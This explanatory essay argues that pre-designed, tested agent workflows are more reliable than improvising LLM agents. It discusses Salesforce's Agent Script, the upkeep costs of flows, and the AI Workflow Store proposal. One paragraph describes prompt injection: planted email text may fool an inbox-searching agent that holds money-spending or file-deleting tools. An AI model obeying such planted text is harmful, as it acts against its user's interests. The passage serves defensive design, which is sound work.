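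Salesforce says language models work best on clean, structured text, so its newest builder stores agents as files that an AI assistant can help draft, test and debug. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, lets developers describe an agent to an assistant, which writes the script in a version of Agent Script that is now open source. Models' ability to work on agents as text may also help explain why a canvas became less important to OpenAI, since people need boxes and arrows more than models do. But the people who approve a flow still have to understand it, and Salesforce kept a canvas next to the script.

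An invented example shows the effect on upkeep. Suppose a flow takes 200 hours to write, the company changes its rules 20 times a year, and each change takes ten hours to make and test. That is 400 hours in the first year, or $40,000 at $100 an hour. If the flow saves 20 cents a conversation compared with a prompt-controlled agent, through lower fees and fewer failures, it pays for itself after 200,000 conversations. If a model does most of the writing and people spend a tenth as many hours reviewing its work, the flow pays for itself after 20,000.

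That would make flows worthwhile for much smaller companies than the airlines and banks that bought them in the 1990s. However, cheaper models also reduce what a flow saves in fees. If the saving fell to two cents, the threshold would return to 200,000, and companies would have to justify a flow by the failures it prevents.

In *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store*, Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues (2026) argue that a personal agent that plans and acts within seconds gives its user an improvised prototype. They say reliability comes from design, testing and gradual release, however capable the model is. They propose that teams of AI agents do this work for each common task and store the resulting workflows for everyone to use, which would spread the cost among users.

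One example is a request to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended by email. An improvising agent searches the inbox, where any message could contain text planted by an attacker, while it has access to tools that can spend money or delete files. A more careful designer might add a "book this" button to emails that recommend a place on a trusted booking site. A model reads the email and fills in the dates, but nothing is booked until the user clicks. If an attacker fools the model that sorts the emails, the worst result is a button in the wrong place. The same workflow could also handle a hotel that Alice recommended on WhatsApp.

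Geambasu and colleagues present a plan and have no results yet. They expect two parts to be hard to automate: thinking of an unusual design such as the button, and finding attacks that nobody has tried. *AgentOrch* also suggests that models can write poor flows, since agents did worse with workflows they had written in advance. Those workflows had not, however, had the long testing that Geambasu and colleagues plan.

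Tests catch only some of this. *LLM-as-Code* proposes that a function written by a model should enter the program only after it passes the caller's tests, and from then on it runs like any other code. But if the same model writes both the flow and the tests, both can contain the same wrong assumption. For example, the model may write a flow that requires an order number and 50 test customers who all have one, so the tests never cover a customer without one.

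So the bottleneck has shifted from writing flows to checking them. In the telephone industry, the client who signed the specification knew the business, and the designers had spent weeks thinking about what callers might do. A company can now get a flow from a model in minutes, with a diagram that looks just as complete, before anyone there has considered, for example, what should happen when a customer has no order number.
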